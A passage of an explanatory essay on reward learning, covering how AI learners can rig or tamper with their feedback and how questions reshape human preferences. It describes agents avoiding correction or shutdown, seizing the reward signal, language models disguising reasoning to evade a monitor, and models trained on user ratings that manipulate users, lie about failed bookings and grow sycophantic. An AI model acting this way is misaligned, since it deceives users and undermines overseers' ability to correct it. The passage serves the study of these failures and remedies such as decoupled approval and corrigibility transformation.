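
An answer that the learner needs may change its beliefs a great deal, but it shouldn't change them in a direction the learner could have predicted. Unriggable processes have this property. For any action $a$ after a history $h$, the average over the possible observations $o$ is what the agent already expected:

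$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, e_\rho(h a o) = e_\rho(h)$$

The agent in the grid fails this test when it knows that the mother will say "banker". Before asking, it gives banking a probability of one half, but it already knows that asking will raise that probability to 1. The chess player passes the test, so passing doesn't prove that a learner's only aim is to learn.

If asking carries no penalty, the answer can't hurt a learner that maximises the expert's true reward, but it can hurt an agent whose target changes with the answer. When both parents would say doctor, asking lowers the standard agent's score from 4.9 to at most 0.7, mostly because of the answer rather than the extra moves.

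*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows another way that rewarding curiosity can go wrong. A learner rewarded for each change in its beliefs can earn more from a series of small updates than from a single large one that reveals strictly more. For example, suppose a learner considers two rewards equally likely and earns the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. A clear answer takes one probability to 1 and the other to 0, which earns 1. A vague answer shifts each probability by 0.25, up or down. Two vague answers also earn 1 in total, but half the time they return the learner to equal probabilities. If it asks a third vague question whenever that happens, it earns 1.25 on average but gains only about 0.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from the clear answer. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem, because the expected gains from successive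 answers add up to the expected total reduction in uncertainty.

Even a learner that can't influence its own reward may have an incentive to influence what other learners conclude. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people who prefer different mixes of vaccines, each with an AI assistant that must learn which mix to make. One assistant could poison the other person to stop them giving feedback, which would change what the other assistant learns and makes. Ward's criterion is that an agent will manipulate someone's answer if influencing it is worth more than observing what it would have been without interference.

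Ward suggests having assistants assume that people's rewards are similar, which makes the other person's honest answer more valuable as evidence. That value falls as the assistant becomes more certain, so the protection may be temporary. The assumption may also be false. And an assistant that values a person's answers highly might interrogate them for as much information as possible.

### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

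Researchers can sometimes rule out an incentive to steer feedback by drawing a diagram of what affects what. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

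Feedback tampering is an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated. In a standard design, the agent's action can change the reward function in use, which affects its later rewards.

Their example is a grid where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent change the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for five designs:

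| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whichever function is in place at each step | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| Current function, anticipating changes | Reward from today's function, knowing that a later function may guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Reward from today's function, planning as if it will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
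| Direct learning | The intended reward, with the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Reward from the function it would have had under a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts that this function favours diamonds and collects them |

An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function has no reason to make that function assign higher rewards. But if it expects the function to be changed, it has a reason to prevent the change. For example, if the agent is currently rewarded for collecting rocks, a corrected version of it would stop collecting them.

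### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write a reward function of its own and put it in the envelope. If the instruction is instead to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, changing the contents achieves nothing.

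The general method picks a default policy $\pi$ and uses the reward that the original process would have produced under it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

This depends on the world and the default policy, not on what the agent actually does. In the grid, it stops the agent from asking the pointless question and from refusing to ask.

The method moves the difficulty to the choice of default policy. Walking to the mother works in the grid because Armstrong and colleagues had already decided that she was right. The agent also has to predict a course of events that never happens, which Everitt and colleagues note can take a lot of computation. And it may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. If the default policy is to do nothing, for example, nobody would have had a reason to tell the agent not to box in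 the neighbour's car, so the agent may ignore that correction when it comes. This is a serious problem when people find out what they want by watching the agent make mistakes.

### Keeping learning and acting apart

A simpler remedy is to finish learning before acting. If the part of the system that asks questions gets no reward from later actions, it has no reason to prefer "C" to "B". But then the system can't start on the pie crust before asking about the filling. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) also point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that once the agent starts to act, a fixed reward can give it a new incentive to hold people to the wishes they had when it learned them.

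In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the user to rate the other. It learns only from the rating.

Suppose an agent can work or press a button that adds 10 to any rating. The user would rate working 1 and pressing 0. An ordinary agent gets ratings for the actions it takes, so it sees 10 for pressing and 1 for working, and it learns to press. A decoupled agent gets ratings for actions chosen independently of the ones it takes. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

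Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. In 3D simulations, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. But the proof doesn't cover a leading question that makes the expert say "C", because the question raises the rating of C and not of B. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the proof leaves out many realistic cases.

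Another option is to shorten the agent's horizon. In *MONA* (2025), an agent considers only the reward for its current step, which includes a human overseer's approval of where that step is likely to lead. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent therefore can't gain by preparing the overseer to give better ratings later. It can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action, so the overseer has to judge that action independently.

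### Treating answers as evidence

The direct learner in the table treats the expert's reward as fixed and the expert's answers as evidence about it, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game. An answer affects the learner's return only by changing what the learner does next, so the learner has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. They assume that the feedback affects nothing else in the world, that the reward doesn't depend on it, and that it carries no information about how the world works.

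The guarantee also depends on how the learner interprets answers. "Start at even odds and believe whatever the expert says" is the rule that the child applies to its parents, even though it sounds like learning about a fixed reward. The agent in the opening example is a direct learner only if it knows that the expert would answer "C" to the leading question regardless of the true reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this from data within the model, because it never observes the true reward. The designer has to specify how likely each answer is under each reward, including answers the agent has influenced. The Boltzmann model describes an expert who chooses freely, so it may not fit an expert under pressure.

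Specifying these likelihoods requires a normative assumption, as *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* also points out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe a related problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning as a possible solution but have concerns about that too.

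Other incentives can remain even when the reward is fixed and the learner interprets answers correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong incentive to gather information might interrogate the user by force. An assistant may also have reasons to interfere with what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this problem in games where the assistant and the person share the same reward.

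### Leaving room for correction

Armstrong and colleagues admit that a learning process is "almost certainly" riggable if humans can modify it at run time, because the agent can influence any modifications that depend on its actions. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

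Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, approaches the problem differently, by letting people change an agent's goal while removing the agent's reason to prevent it. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any correction at no cost. Its new reward then values each action as if the agent were refusing corrections, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{I}(i = 1)$$

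Here $a_0$ is an action taken while refusing corrections, $a_1$ is the same action taken while accepting them, and $Q_G$ is the value under the original goal. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent accepts corrections and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target and may receive a request to shut down on the way. It can go directly or make a detour to disable the requests. With some illustrative values and a bonus of 0.1, the transformation has this effect:

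| Action | Original value, refusing | Original value, accepting | New reward, refusing | New reward, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go directly | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Disable requests first | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.1 |

The original goal favours going directly and refusing to shut down. If the designers only banned refusals, the robot would make the detour. Under the new reward, the robot goes directly and accepts the shutdown request.

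Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until a correction arrives. The method worked in grid experiments. When Hudson applied it to language models through their prompts, they became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. The method does not discourage an agent from blocking corrections when doing so has no downside for it, so designers have to ensure that interfering with the correction channel has at least a small downside.

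The new reward values every action as if the agent will refuse corrections, so the content of a correction can't affect that reward. The agent therefore has no reason to steer the expert towards a particular correction, but it also has no reason to ask for one unless the original goal gives it a reason. A direct learner has a reason to ask, but it may disregard a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest a direct learner that plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. It would still ask questions, and it would have no incentive to stop the user from replacing the process with a fixed reward function if the learning went wrong.

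## How questioning and feedback can change the expert's answers

An expert who has always lived in room A may never have thought about whether they prefer B or C. If a direct learner asks "B or C?", the expert might form a preference on hearing the question, and a different one if the learner words it another way. The learner would then be wrong to assume that the expert already has a preference and that asking won't change it. Unlimited answers would show how the expert responds to each kind of question, but there might be no single reward function to identify.

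### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1973, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment they had run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, with probability 11/12 | 24 chips, with probability 1/12 | 9 chips |
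| Long shot | 79 chips, with probability 2/12 | 5 chips, with probability 10/12 | 9 chips |

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reports that players chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. For most players in this last group, a learner would draw opposite conclusions about which bet they valued more, depending on whether it asked them to choose or to name prices.

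The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested 13 possible explanations that would have made the result irrelevant to economics, but the reversals persisted. Later work found that only about 10% of reversals came from people with circular preferences, who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rest came from a mismatch between choices and prices, mostly because people priced the long shot too high relative to their choices. When asked for a price, people seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money.

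If the players had fixed preferences and reported them badly when naming prices, a learner could correct for the bias. But Slovic warns that judging a price too high doesn't show that the choice reflects the true preference. In another study, people compared two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Deciding which answers to trust requires a normative assumption, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

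Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This shows that people can learn to give consistent answers, but not whether they discovered a preference they already had or acquired a new one. Slovic also limits the theory to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. An active learner's questions about gambles that last forever call for such decisions.

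### Does a question change what people do next?

Questions may also affect behaviour, which is a problem for a learner that asks first and watches afterwards. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) compared purchases by people who had and hadn't answered a question about their buying intentions. In a sample of more than 40,000, answering one question about buying a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. Repeated questions made people with little intention to buy even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people with experience of the product.

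Suppose the learner asks whether the expert plans to spend time in B, and the expert says yes and then goes there. If the question made the visit more likely, the answer and the visit aren't independent pieces of evidence, and a learner that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

A question may change an expert's answers without changing what the expert wants. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons gave students information about unfamiliar chocolate bars and later let them choose one. Asking a general question about trying such bars made students more likely to choose bars they already had in mind and liked, and less likely to choose ones they had in mind and disliked. Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir ran a similar experiment in *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*. After a question about their intentions, 76% of students chose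 their favourite bar, compared with 57% after a question about their attitudes. If questions mainly bring existing preferences to mind, they could make behaviour a better guide to the reward. However, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, by Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), combined 116 tests of the effect and found little support for this explanation.

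Wood and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. Later evidence points to a smaller effect, at least for health. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and estimated an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share from 50% to about 53%. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. The estimate was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six preregistered trials and 0.09 in the other 37.

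A single survey question therefore probably has little effect on most people's health behaviour. The trials are weaker evidence about a learner that asks the same person hundreds of questions, mostly on matters where that person is undecided.

### When the reward itself can change

Carroll and colleagues add changing preferences to the usual model of an environment. At each step, the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects how they judge outcomes, including beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action by the AI can change both the outside world and the person, so the dynamics become

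$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and exactly how its actions change them, so it has nothing left to identify. Its designers still have to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

Suppose A is locked, and an assistant decides where the expert spends each of the next ten steps. The expert starts out rating B at 0.4 and C at 0. After a step in C, the expert gets used to it and rates C at 0.9 and B at 0. A step in B restores the original ratings. If the assistant does nothing, the expert stays in B. Without discounting, the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare have these results:

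| Objective | Which reward function judges each step | Where the expert goes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The one the expert has at the start | B, for a score of 4 instead of 0 |
| Real-time | The one the expert has at that step | C, for 8.1 instead of 4 |
| Final | The one the expert has at the end | C, for 9 instead of 4 |
| Myopic | The current one, looking only one step ahead | B |
| Natural shifts | The one the expert would have had by then without the assistant | B |
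| Constrained real-time | The current one, but the assistant may not alter how the expert's preferences develop | B |
| Privileged | One the designers consider correct, such as what the expert would want on reflection | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and the plan must be at least as good as doing nothing under each | B |

The real-time objective permits any change to the expert whose later gains outweigh its earlier losses. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and a permanent change. In those cases, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best available without it. The final objective permits even more, because it ignores the expert's original view. Under that objective, even an assistant that plans a single step would send the expert to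 C.

Judging everything by the initial reward can stop people from changing their minds, even though it seems safer. If the expert had started out preferring C, the assistant would maintain that preference, and would restore it if they came to prefer B for some other reason. Judging by the initial reward can also push someone away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

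The natural-shifts objective can make the same mistake with Derek, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. A myopic assistant can't plan to persuade people over a long period, but it may still show them clickbait that gets their attention now and erodes their trust later. Using the expert's reflective preferences would solve the problem if designers knew those preferences. But identifying them requires a judgement about which reflections count, and the expert might never come to hold the preferences that the assistant is serving.

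As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematical description may not contain enough information to settle which influence is acceptable. Suppose C is where the expert does physiotherapy exercises, which they dislike at first and later value. The numbers are the same, but many people would now want the assistant to encourage C, even if leaving the expert in B seemed better before.

### What feedback has taught language models

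Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles optimizing the final objective, because the judge gives a verdict after reading the response. If the response changes the judge's mind, the reward reflects the judge's new view.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of such an incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

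The booking case relies on users not seeing what happened, but in another of their settings the user changes. Simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic but argue that a model could single out the few users who do respond this way. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

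The remedies tested were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the changes. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what a model can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how often real users provide it.

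A model can also become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users who are wrong, without changing anyone's preferences. It is enough if raters already favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, model training as multiplying the probability of each response by $e^{kr}$ and rescaling, where $r$ is its learned reward and $k$ is the strength of the training. If $g$ is 1 for responses that agree with the user's mistake and 0 for others, training changes the frequency of agreement by

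$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g, e^{kr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}$$

where both quantities refer to the model before training. Suppose the model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and raters pick agreement over correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then has a reward about 0.41 higher than correction. With $k = 1$, the model will agree 27% of the time, and with $k = 5$, about 65%. A slight bias among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model.

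Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. For each question where a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

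But human raters don't favour agreement everywhere. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly responses in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user. Ties were the most common result, but raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Some of this preference was appropriate because the user was right. For false or unsupportable claims about moral and personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. The datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the gaps differ.

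Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values such as empathy and supportiveness that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. A small model trained with scoring rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played them down.

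Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A learner needs information about a person to infer what that person wants, but the same information can make a model less likely to contradict them.

These two 2026 studies give good evidence that feedback can reward agreement. But neither measured whether a model's agreement changed what people wanted afterwards, so they don't show how much trained models alter their raters' preferences.

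### Recordings also affect people, and some influence is welcome

A learner that only watches can also affect the expert. Miles and colleagues define "measurement reactivity" as any effect of measurement on what people think, feel or do, including measurement by devices. For example, an expert who knows there is a camera in room C may avoid the room for that reason alone. The trials that Miles and colleagues combined don't show how large the effect of recording is, because they tested questionnaires and interviews, not recordings.

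A system can also influence people without asking questions. A recommender system that learns only from clicks still chooses what people see next. Carroll and colleagues argue that training such a system to maximise clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, so the system can gain by changing users' tastes.

The objection is right that recordings aren't neutral, but they are less vulnerable to manipulation by the learner than answers to its questions. A camera may distort the expert's behaviour, but the distortion isn't selected to suit the learner. A learner that gains from hearing "C" can search through thousands of possible questions for one that produces this answer, which makes the learning process riggable.

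Influencing an expert can also improve their answers. Suppose the expert prefers room B because they wrongly believe that room C has no heating. Telling them about the heating may change their answer, but they still want a warm room. If the learner represents the reward as depending on warmth and models the expert's beliefs separately, the reward it is trying to learn stays the same. This won't work if advice or experience changes what the expert cares about, as teaching and therapy often do.

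ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow influence that is clearly good. If the assistant could unlock A, which the expert rates at 1 both before and after getting used to C, ParetoUD would let it take the expert there. But it would forbid the physiotherapy, because the expert's original reward function counts against it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective may often permit only inaction. They expect that designers will have to choose between this much caution and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

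Doctors face a similar choice when they ask for informed consent. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors help construct a patient's preference when they explain the options, and that they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. For environmental surveys, Slovic and two colleagues recommended breaking a complex choice into its separate aspects and helping people combine them. They compared the designers of such surveys to architects, because they help build people's values, rather than to archaeologists, who uncover what already exists.

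A learner could similarly show the casino players that their choices between bets conflict with their prices, and ask them to reconsider. The players might then settle on preferences that a single reward function can represent, but another equally fair procedure might have led them to different preferences.
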